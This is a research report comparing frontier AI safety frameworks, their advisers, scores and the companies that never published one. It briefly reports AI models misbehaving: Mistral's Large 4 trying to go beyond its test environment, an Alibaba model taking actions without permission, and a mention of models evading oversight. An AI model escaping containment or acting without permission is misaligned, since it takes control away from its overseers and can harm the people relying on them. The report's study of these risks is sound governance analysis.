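Cabral (2025), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*, reported the launch on 6 February. The framework has four levels of safeguards for releasing a model and another four for protecting it from theft. But G42 planned to spend the next six months setting up the governance and defining the capabilities in more detail. Its advisers evidently helped G42 publish a plan before the company had built the organisation to carry it out.

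Advisers can also spread frameworks to companies that have little to do with the leading three. G42 had promised governments a framework, and METR and SaferAI helped it produce one. This account does not assume that G42 wanted to match a rival.

### Whether similar wording shows copying

If companies got their ideas from advisers, some phrases should appear in METR's or the Forum's texts and in later frameworks, but not in Anthropic's. Four similarities allow a rough test of this.

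| Wording or idea | Where an adviser used it | Later framework | Earlier use by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous replication and adaptation" | METR's proposal, September 2023 | Magic, July 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, October 2023 |
| "Hazardous" capabilities | METR's template, December 2024 or later | G42, February 2025 | No close match in the leaders' thresholds |
| "Critical capability" thresholds | The Forum's brief, November 2024 | Amazon, February 2025 | Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", May 2024 |
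| Four levels of weapons risk, from low to critical | METR's reprint of OpenAI's scale, August 2024 | Microsoft, February 2025 | OpenAI, December 2023 |

The phrase about autonomous replication is the best evidence of METR's influence. METR used it to describe a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. Magic probably did not take its wording from Anthropic, whose equivalent threshold was for "autonomous replication in the lab". But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government had all used METR's phrase by the time Magic published, so Magic could have got it from any of them.

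"Hazardous" is an ordinary word and would prove little by itself, but here it fits what G42 had already said about METR's help. METR's template may have come after G42's framework, in which case both could reflect how METR was writing at the time.

Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resembles "critical capability and risk thresholds" in the Forum's brief. But the Forum may have combined Google DeepMind's "critical capability" with Anthropic's "thresholds", and Amazon could have done the same without reading the brief.

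**Microsoft's** scale is the strongest sign of borrowing from a rival. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached "medium" if it helped existing experts make a known weapon. It reached "high" if it helped experts make a new weapon or helped people with basic training make a known one. "Critical" included helping an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft used the same four labels and almost the same progression. The two companies were partners with a joint safety board, so Microsoft had little need to learn about OpenAI's scale from METR.

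G42's wording suggests that copying and advice can overlap. One of its thresholds covers help for a person with "only introductory biology experience". OpenAI's 2023 text gave an "introductory undergraduate biology course" as an example of basic training, and METR had reprinted that passage in August 2024. METR may have passed OpenAI's wording to G42, though the idea is simple enough that G42 could have reached it independently.

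A company can therefore copy its rivals through a shared adviser. METR's comparison consisted largely of the leaders' clauses, and the Forum drew on the same texts, so a company that followed either one was partly following Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a company that used a rival's wording did not necessarily adopt a framework because the rival had one. G42 could have borrowed OpenAI's threshold simply to finish a document it had promised to governments.

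Advice also explains the content of frameworks much better than their timing. METR's outline had been public for more than sixteen months when most signatories published. If the lack of a template had been the main obstacle, more of them would probably have published in 2024. For a company such as G42, though, expert help may have been what allowed it to meet the deadline.

### How independent the advisers were

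The Forum was not independent of the companies it advised. Its members helped determine its guidance, so a company that followed it was meeting a standard that developers had largely set for themselves. Members could also cite the guidance as the industry's view of what the Seoul commitments required. The Forum was open about its members' role and acknowledged that other approaches might also meet the commitments.

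Painter, METR's policy director, describes it in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* as a non-profit that mostly develops tests for dangerous capabilities. Frameworks commit companies to running such tests, so their spread increases demand for METR's expertise. METR also promoted the format, advised Anthropic and G42, and then compared companies' frameworks, which gives it a stake in the idea succeeding. However, its comparisons record which companies left out thresholds or conditions for halting, and its proposal has included a warning since at least October 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

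The British government relied on some of the same people, so a small group helped invent the format, advise governments on it and judge what companies produced. GovAI co-organised the San Francisco conference and handled requests to attend, and it had also designed a rubric for grading frameworks. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of its proposal, had advised the government's AI taskforce in 2023.

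The government also consulted people who were not committed to the format. Its list for San Francisco included the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long regulated a dangerous technology, and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry. SaferAI was not on the October list, but it helped G42 publish a framework four months later.

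## Whether frameworks written for the Paris deadline were thinner

On average, the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit contain fewer and vaguer commitments than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the later frameworks vary a lot. Some companies published fairly full documents within days of the Paris summit, while Magic's, published more than six months before the summit, was thin.

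### How the twelve frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that had advised G42. Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages of frameworks and scored each company on 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the practice, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A definite promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that counted equally: identifying risks, deciding how much risk to accept, reducing risks, and governance.

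The second measure is how many of METR's nine common elements each framework contains, counted from the March and December 2025 editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Developer | SaferAI score | METR elements, March 2025 | METR elements, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before Seoul** | | | |
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 | 9 |
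| **After Seoul** | | | |
| G42 | 24% | 9 | 9 |
| Meta | 21% | 8 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 | 9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 | 8 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 6 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3 | 5 |
| Magic | 11% | 7 | 7 |
| Naver | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Cohere | 8% | 3 | 4 |

The three early developers average 29% on SaferAI's scale, and the nine later ones average 15.8%. The later developers averaged 6.3 of the elements on METR's list in March and 6.9 in December, while each of the early three had nine.

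All the SaferAI scores are low, with a median of 18%, because the researchers borrowed their standard, which they call aspirational, from older high-risk industries. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether a framework is good enough.

The later frameworks score lower than the early ones in all four areas. The gap is widest in reducing risks, where the three early frameworks average 35% and the nine later ones average 16%. It is narrowest in deciding how much risk to accept, at 23% against 15%, because almost every company scored badly there. No company stated both the severity and the likelihood of harm it would tolerate.

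### Problems with comparing the averages

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the difference. Google DeepMind scored 20%, close to Microsoft and Amazon and lower than G42 and Meta. So the early developers did not all write better frameworks than the later ones.

SaferAI also scored the versions current in 2025, not the first ones. By then all three early developers had revised their frameworks, while most of the later companies were still on their first text. Part of the gap could reflect the early developers' extra time and practice.

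However, revising a framework did not always improve its score. Stelling and colleagues list several changes by the early developers that cost them points:

- Anthropic's first version had a numerical safety buffer, a more detailed procedure for emergencies and a plan for pausing. The version they scored had lost these. Anthropic also relaxed its security standard for insiders one week before it released a model that had to meet the standard.
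- OpenAI's beta set up a dedicated team effort to look for new categories of risk. Its second version no longer promised this.
- Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had a threshold for models that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "governance function".

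The first versions might therefore have scored higher than the revised ones on some criteria and lower on others. A fairer test would compare every company's first version, but the study doesn't include a full set of scores for them.

G42's third place calls for separate caution because SaferAI, which did the scoring, had also advised G42, as the study discloses. G42 did best on the kind of governance that SaferAI recommends. It was the only company with a formal risk committee of managers, and it promised annual external audits, scoring 90% on both. The researchers may have judged it fairly, but G42's advisers already had a similar idea of what a good framework should contain. Without G42, the later companies average 14.8%, which slightly widens the gap between early and late adopters.

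In SaferAI's ratings, Meta beat Google DeepMind by a single point, which a few different judgements could reverse. Meta earned it with concrete accounts of how a catastrophe might happen, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network and stealing its secrets without human help. Meta also had the strongest plan for spotting new risks after release, while Google DeepMind used more optional wording. Two other assessments put Google DeepMind ahead, but they also covered evidence such as safety research and published test reports, whereas SaferAI looked only at the frameworks. One of them, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

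### Why METR's list favours the early three

METR's count is biased toward the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. Its list began as the features those three had in common, so they could hardly have scored less than nine. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that METR extended the comparison to twelve companies to see how far the newer frameworks had "the same components".

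A company that managed risk well in some other way would get no credit in METR's count, which therefore measures how closely the later frameworks resemble the early ones, and only indirectly how good they are. The count is still useful for studying how frameworks spread. By December 2025, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had adopted the whole design, and Amazon had adopted all of it except conditions for halting development. NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere had adopted about half.

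The count also doesn't measure how strong each element is. A company gets the same credit for a vague condition for halting as for a precise one, so Microsoft could match Anthropic's count of nine even though its SaferAI score was about half of Anthropic's.

SaferAI's criteria are less circular because many come from older industries, but they also draw on existing AI practice. One criterion is that companies repeat tests both at fixed intervals and whenever computing power grows by a set amount. Anthropic had scheduled its tests this way since 2023, and it was the only company to score 100% on that criterion.

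Even so, the two measures rank the later companies similarly. On both, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon rank highest and Cohere ranks last. The differences between the later frameworks are therefore unlikely to come only from how one group of reviewers counted.

Some of the later companies also did things the early three had not. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, the five that the researchers considered to have the most capable models. Amazon described its security in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards it used, and scored 74% for its measures against theft, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills, and Naver gave final decisions to its board or a risk committee. These companies seem to have drawn on their existing corporate procedures as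 well as on their rivals' frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company far from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

### A thin framework and a fuller one

Cohere and Microsoft both published frameworks in February 2025, so comparing them helps show what "thin" means in practice. Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models mainly to businesses, and its framework focuses on risks to those customers.

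| | Cohere | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| What it rates | The likelihood and severity of each harm | How dangerous a model's abilities are |
| Threshold for stronger safeguards | None that reviewers found | Risk levels from low to critical |
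| Repeat tests | No schedule | At least every six months |
| Conditions for halting | None that reviewers found | For both development and release, but vague |
| Responsibility | The chief scientist, on the chief executive's authority | Designated senior executives |

Cohere chooses which risks to work on by considering what harm its models could do, then rating how likely and how severe each harm would be. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for this, the highest score of the twelve. Cohere also promises to check its security controls continuously, and it has outside specialists try to break into its systems.

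Cohere's framework leaves out some of the dangers that most other frameworks exist to address, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves. Cohere argues that studies of such risks are immature and often lack a clear theory of how the harm would happen. This position is defensible, and most other companies don't explain why they exclude a risk. But Cohere doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

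More seriously, nothing in Cohere's framework links a test result to an action. SaferAI found no risk thresholds in it and scored Cohere 0% on both capability testing and its policy on halting development. If SaferAI is right, Cohere missed a central part of the Seoul commitments, which required some kind of threshold.

Microsoft rates models on a four-level scale by how much they help and whom they help. The scale closely resembles the one in OpenAI's first framework. For example, a model reaches the high level if it gives someone with a science degree meaningful help with a known weapon.

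Suppose Microsoft and Cohere each found that its newest model could give real help to a science graduate who wanted to make a known biological weapon. Microsoft would rate the model high-risk, apply the security measures its framework lists for that level, add safeguards against misuse and retest the model with them in place. Its framework also contains conditions for holding the model back if the safeguards were not enough. Cohere's staff would assess the likelihood and severity of the harm and decide what to do. They might well reach the same decision as Microsoft, but an outsider could not have predicted it from Cohere's framework.

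Microsoft's framework has other strengths. It requires testers to try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. It also promises internal audits and lets staff report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

Yet Microsoft scored only 18% overall, and its 7% for identifying risks was level with Cohere's. It doesn't explain why it chose its three risks, describe step by step how a model might cause a disaster, or say how it would control a model that was trying to evade oversight. Its framework has the whole structure of an early framework, but much less reasoning to justify where it set its levels.

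A framework with more commitments isn't necessarily better. The grading rubric that Alaga and colleagues published five months before the Paris deadline has seven criteria. One is how difficult a company's commitments are to meet, and Cohere might do better than Microsoft on it. But another is whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and Cohere's gives little reason to think it would for catastrophic risks.

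### What xAI removed after its draft

xAI had more time than its rivals to improve its text. It published a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August. The draft was tentative, but it proposed specific thresholds, based on scores in published tests of dangerous knowledge. The final version dropped them.

The timing makes this look worse. xAI removed the draft's limits about a month after it released Grok 4 in July. The model's results on tests of hacking ability had exceeded those limits, according to an AI Lab Watch assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, despite a commitment to share such results. xAI may have concluded that the limits were badly chosen, since a test score can be a poor guide to real danger, but it published no explanation of the changes that would let outsiders judge this.

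xAI weakened other promises as well:

| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Would test xAI's safeguards | May receive fuller versions of xAI's publications |
| Law enforcement | xAI would notify it immediately | xAI "may notify" it |
| General wording | Mostly "would" | Mostly "may" |

The final version of xAI's framework gives the most concrete account of how a model could contribute to a biological weapon, broken down into five steps. It defines unacceptable misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It also protects staff who report breaches. But it includes almost nothing about how xAI secures its models, and it scored 5% for reducing risks, the lowest of the twelve.

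METR's count for xAI nevertheless rose from five elements to six, so a framework can gain elements while its promises get weaker. METR credited the final version with accountability and the new halting conditions, but withdrew the credit for a testing schedule. It still lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, presumably because the text still refers to "quantitative thresholds". As a halting condition, Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it finds the risks unjustifiable.

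### The same pattern without a deadline

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that the US government first secured in July 2023. They broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company paid outsiders to find flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

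The average score was 53%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13.3%. Later signatories had less time to publish evidence, but the first two groups each had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

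Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored higher, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. This is largely the same finding, because the Forum's six members were all among the first seven signatories. The seventh was Inflection, which scored 36.7%, below the average of the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing early did less to raise a company's score than being the kind of company that joins the Forum. Membership itself earned companies some credit for sharing information about risks, but that was too small a part of the score to explain a gap of 34 points.

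SaferAI's scores show a similar division among the later frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the Forum members that published after Seoul, score 19% on average and include an average of 8.7 of METR's elements. The other six score 14% and include six elements on average. The three members are also far larger than Cohere or Magic, with more lawyers, security staff and established procedures. So the difference could come from the Forum's guidance, the companies' resources, or both.

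Wang and colleagues found that early signers of the White House commitments outperformed late ones, even though those commitments gave companies no summit deadline for publishing a framework. This kind of gap can therefore arise without a rush to publish. The comparison is not exact, because Wang and colleagues studied what companies had done and SaferAI studied what they had promised to do.

### Haste, weaker models and weaker motives

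Haste is the most obvious explanation for thin frameworks, since many companies published within days of the Paris summit. It probably explains some unfinished work, such as xAI's draft and the governance that G42 still had to set up.

But the signatories had nearly nine months, while Anthropic took about three months to draft the first framework from scratch. Magic had not committed to publishing a framework when it released one in July 2024, and that framework scored 11%. Microsoft and G42 worked to the same deadline as Cohere and included every element on METR's list.

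Most companies did not fill the gaps in their frameworks after the summit, which suggests that haste was not the main problem. Between March and December 2025, the later nine gained only five elements in total. Two of those were for Meta and Cohere, for which METR listed no new version, so METR may have read the same texts more generously.

**Less capable models** explain more of the pattern. A company whose models are far from dangerous has less to test and fewer safeguards to describe, which would fit the especially wide gap in reducing risks. Magic named four dangers but put off writing detailed tests for them until it was ready to release a frontier coding model. NVIDIA had no frontier models in development when it revised its framework. The five companies that SaferAI placed at the frontier score 25% on average, and the other seven score 15%.

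This explanation has exceptions too. G42 scored well without being near the frontier, though it had expert help. xAI scored below the median even though its models were among the most capable. A company with modest models can also set thresholds in advance, as in METR's template for such developers, and doing so is a small burden if it doesn't expect to reach them soon.

**A weaker motive** is harder to observe. A company that wrote a framework mainly to keep a promise to governments needed to publish something by February, but no official was going to grade it, so the company would have little reason to add demanding commitments. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the White House scores, that companies already working in the promised way have less to lose by promising it.

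xAI is the strongest case for this explanation. Its models were capable, and it had six months after the deadline to finish its text, yet it made several promises weaker. For Cohere, disagreement seems at least as likely as indifference, given what its chief executive said at Seoul. Optional wording is not good evidence of a weak motive by itself, since Google DeepMind also added it to a framework that it had first written before any deadline applied.

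Nine later companies are too few for a statistical test to separate these causes, and several causes probably apply to the same company. Haste seems to have mattered least. The evidence best supports weaker models and different business priorities as explanations for Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA and Magic, and a weak motive as the explanation for xAI.

Future revisions could help settle the question. If companies wrote thin frameworks because their models posed little danger, they can be expected to add thresholds and stronger safeguards as their models improve. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had not added capability thresholds by December 2025.

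## Signatories that published nothing and developers that never signed

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu, were still building large models in June 2026 and had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers that never signed, had not published one either. So a promise to governments did not guarantee a framework, and none of these four companies had followed the examples that others had been setting for more than two years.

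### The eight signatories

METR lists 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no framework. METR also does not count the documents that IBM and Samsung published, though both companies may believe they kept their promise. Samsung's document covers only on-device AI, meaning models small enough to run on a phone or household appliance.

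| Signatory | Closest thing to a framework | Position as a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | None found | Had scaled back its largest training runs by early 2025 |
| Inflection | Its answer to the UK's request in 2023 | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 |
| MiniMax | None found | Still trains large general-purpose models |
| Mistral | A safety classifier for other companies to use | Announced its largest model in October 2026 |
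| Technology Innovation Institute | None found | Trains the Falcon models, most of them fairly small |
| Zhipu | An emergency plan, described in a survey | Still trains large general-purpose models |
| IBM | A summary of its existing practices | Mostly trains small models for businesses |
| Samsung | A framework for on-device AI | Mostly trains models for its own products |

Five of the eight were unlikely to build one of the world's most capable models. Two months before it signed, Inflection had lost the team that trained its models, and 01.AI signed at about the time it stopped competing on model size. These companies had little to test for, so a framework may have seemed pointless. But they had still promised to publish one, and NVIDIA, which was in a similar position, did. None of the five seems to have explained publicly why it didn't.

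This excuse doesn't apply to MiniMax, Mistral and Zhipu. It is unclear whether MiniMax has published anything since December 2025. Two of its employees contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that brings together companies, researchers and officials. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance, which are the central parts of a framework. However, the report does not represent the position of any institution, so their contribution shows only that some MiniMax staff know the idea.

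### Zhipu's safety work without a framework

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has confirmed that it has no published framework. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked the nine developers it grades how far they had implemented their frameworks. Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote the answer options, so the "yet" doesn't mean Zhipu has promised to publish one.

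In its other answers, Zhipu reported a fair amount of safety work. It said that at least ten technical staff work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. It also said that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had held a full emergency drill in the past year, named an incident commander and set up round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. The institute could not verify these claims.

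Most of these measures help a company react after something has gone wrong. A framework would also require Zhipu to state in advance which test results would stop it from releasing a model.

Zhipu has an internal plan for keeping human-level AI safe and under control. It told the institute that it had not published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained about the solutions. The same reasoning might explain why Zhipu has not published a safety framework, though it did not say so. That would be a weak excuse, because OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first frameworks before they had settled such questions.

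Zhipu's leaders seem to have some concern about catastrophic risk. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. No corporate leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute observed that leaders at all four companies had become more explicit about existential risks, but that their words had not yet led to quantitative safety plans.

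Zhipu did not produce a framework, even though it was concerned about the risks, had promised governments that it would, and had some working safety procedures. It may have had no reason to hurry, since no official punished it for missing the deadline.

### Mistral and the argument from open weights

Mistral, a French company, is harder to excuse because it signed in May 2024, works in a region with strict AI rules and is still building larger models. On 6 October 2026 it announced Large 4, its largest model so far, with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It had released the model for download by 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

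The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral and ranked it last of the nine companies it assessed. Mistral had not answered the institute's survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it would have missed anything Mistral published with its new model.

Mistral disputed the ranking when asked about it for AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. The company argued that the institute had designed its criteria for closed models, which a developer keeps on its own servers. Mistral releases many of its models with open weights, so customers can download them, adjust them and decide how to use them. It said those customers can build safety controls that suit their own situation.

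This argument has some merit. A company that tests its own systems for weaknesses may need a model to write attack code, while a model on a mental health service should refuse. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a small classifier that the company has published for this purpose. The user writes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the classifier turns its yes-or-no answer into a score between zero and one. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports tests in which it equalled an OpenAI classifier about seven times its size at checking text.

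But a customer's classifier protects only that customer's service, and someone who downloads the model to plan an attack will not install one. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so its last real chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to release the weights. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason than other developers to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release.

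Developers can also apply a framework to open-weight models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained its open model, gpt-oss, to be better at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, and had published the results. This let it estimate the worst that an outsider could do with the model after further training. Meta also published a framework while releasing its main models openly. The institute ranked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu above Mistral, and all three release many open-weight models too.

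Mistral does follow some practices found in frameworks. According to Reuters' *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, it planned to let some cybersecurity experts and state authorities test a version of Large 4 with fewer safety barriers before the full release. The model had also tried to go beyond its test environment, and Mistral contained it with software. However, Mistral announced the 27 October release date at the same time as the preview, which suggests that it did not expect the outside tests to change its decision. A company with a framework would have had to say what test result could change that decision.

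Mistral may also have an unpublished framework. It signed the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office one, and it told AFP that it complies with the EU's AI law. Even if it has given regulators a framework, it hasn't kept the promise it made at Seoul to publish one.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is sceptical of the risks that frameworks address. When American executives warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he called their comments self-serving, according to Reuters. He may see frameworks as a practice that suits larger competitors. This would explain why he hasn't followed their example, but not why Mistral signed.

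Failing to publish doesn't seem to have hurt Mistral commercially. It raised €3 billion in its latest funding round, and one of the new investors was Samsung, another signatory whose document METR does not count. If investors and customers don't care whether a developer has a framework, its rivals' frameworks put little pressure on it.

### Developers that never signed

No public record seems to exist of which companies the British and Korean governments approached before May 2024, so it is hard to tell which non-signatories refused and which were never asked. Alibaba and Tencent had attended the Bletchley summit six months earlier, so British officials at least had contacts at both. Three of the newer Western developers were too young to be obvious candidates.

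| Developer | Situation in May 2024 | Known safety documents or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Already trained large models | Disclosures about its models' tendency to misbehave |
| DeepSeek | Already trained large models | Reported tests for self-replication and hacking, unpublished |
| Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent | Already trained large models | No framework on METR's list |
| Moonshot AI | Founded in 2023, already had a chatbot | No framework on METR's list |
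| Xiaomi | Large electronics company, not yet a leading developer | No framework on METR's list |
| Safe Superintelligence | Did not exist until June 2024 | No framework on METR's list |
| Thinking Machines | Launched in February 2025 | No framework on METR's list |
| Reflection AI | New start-up, launched publicly in 2025 | No framework on METR's list |

None of these ten companies published any of the twelve frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute confirmed that DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no published framework in June 2026. The other eight may have published one in 2026, and California's law may require some of the American companies to do so if they grow large enough.

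DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, two abilities that many frameworks cover. If so, it takes at least some of these risks seriously. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that the company did not disclose the results. It has not published thresholds either, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests affected any release.

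The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited **Alibaba** with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developers' intentions. They also judged that it had properly handled an incident in which one of its models took actions without permission. The company divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a separate security team. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba received an F for risk assessment, because reviewers found little of substance to assess.

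Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent also contributed to the World Internet Conference report that recommends setting thresholds in advance. SaferAI staff contributed too, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked on the Cambridge review of companies' safety policies in 2023, was one of the report's two leaders. The idea has therefore reached these Chinese companies through some of the people who promoted or assessed it elsewhere.

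The newer Western companies are a weaker test of whether rivals' examples matter. Safe Superintelligence planned at its launch to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it had no customers who could compare it with Anthropic. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines had been operating publicly for less than a year when METR compiled its December list. Anthropic was more than two years old when it published its first policy.

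Magic published its framework before it joined the commitments, which suggests that rivals' examples can sometimes be enough to get a company to publish. But Magic is a start-up close to the companies that invented the format, and none of the companies in the table is known to have followed its example.

### Why Chinese developers have not followed

In a rough comparison of Chinese companies, signing made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. None of the three signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published one by December 2025, and neither had any of the seven non-signatories in the table. However, MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the Paris deadline.

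One possible reason is that Chinese developers already have to satisfy their own government. Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and avoids discrimination. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to check. A company that has met these requirements may see little benefit in publishing a separate document that won't help it get approval. Many of the developers have also signed China's industry safety commitments.

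But these duties can't replace a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds that the duties mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommends that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks. A model could pass a check for political content and still help someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI.

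Some tests for dangerous abilities take place outside the companies. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and judged two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. If regulators rely on such tests, a developer may let the regulators decide which abilities are too dangerous.

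Chinese companies may also have less reputation to lose in the countries where frameworks are common. A company that sells mostly at home gains little from a better grade in an English-language ranking. This explanation fits Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, better than Zhipu, which answered it and also has business abroad. According to Reuters, Mistral began offering Zhipu's GLM 5.3 model to its customers in August 2026. At least one European partner was therefore willing to work with Zhipu despite its lack of a framework.

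Peer emulation also depends on which companies a developer sees as its peers, and companies tend to compare themselves with their closest competitors. DeepSeek may pay more attention to Alibaba and Moonshot than to Anthropic when it decides what a responsible developer should publish. As long as none of the three Chinese companies has a framework, none looks careless beside the others. If so, one leading Chinese company could prompt others in China to publish frameworks by publishing its own, as Anthropic hoped to do with its rivals in 2023.

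The nearest Chinese equivalent so far comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that trains its own models and did not sign at Seoul. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, whose head had welcomed the Seoul commitments. Under the framework, a developer whose model approaches a "yellow line" should strengthen its protections and add oversight before continuing, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the laboratory names published biology tests for measuring how close a model is to that line.

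This framework comes closest to being an exception among the non-signatories, because its structure closely resembles that of the Western frameworks. But the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it mainly as an example for other developers to adopt, and METR did not count it among the twelve company frameworks in December 2025. The laboratory also doesn't compete for customers as DeepSeek and Alibaba do, so its example probably puts less pressure on them than a commercial rival's would.

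## China's industry safety commitments

Most large Chinese developers without a framework have signed a different safety promise. On 24 December 2024, seven weeks before the Paris summit, seventeen companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, launched by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, also signed. The text resembles the Seoul commitments in many places, but a company could keep every promise in it without publishing a framework, setting a capability threshold or halting a model.

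### The six clauses beside the Seoul text

The table compares the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the nearest promises made at Seoul.

| Clause | What the Chinese signatories promise | Nearest Seoul promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | Name a leader and a team for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", take safety measures for open-source releases | Assign roles and resources; set thresholds for intolerable risk and say what happens at them |
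| II | Red-team models before releasing or updating them | Assess severe risks before deployment; red-team for severe threats |
| III | Protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks | No close match; Seoul covers theft of unreleased weights |
| IV | Test infrastructure for weaknesses, report them and prepare for incidents | Invest in cybersecurity; encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities |
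| V | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a framework and explain what part outsiders play |
| VI | Research the safety of new uses such as agents and robots, and share the findings | Research the risks AI poses to society |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the language in the Chinese commitments was identical to that in the Seoul commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. In both, companies promise to use red teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also promise to use AI to help with society's greatest problems.

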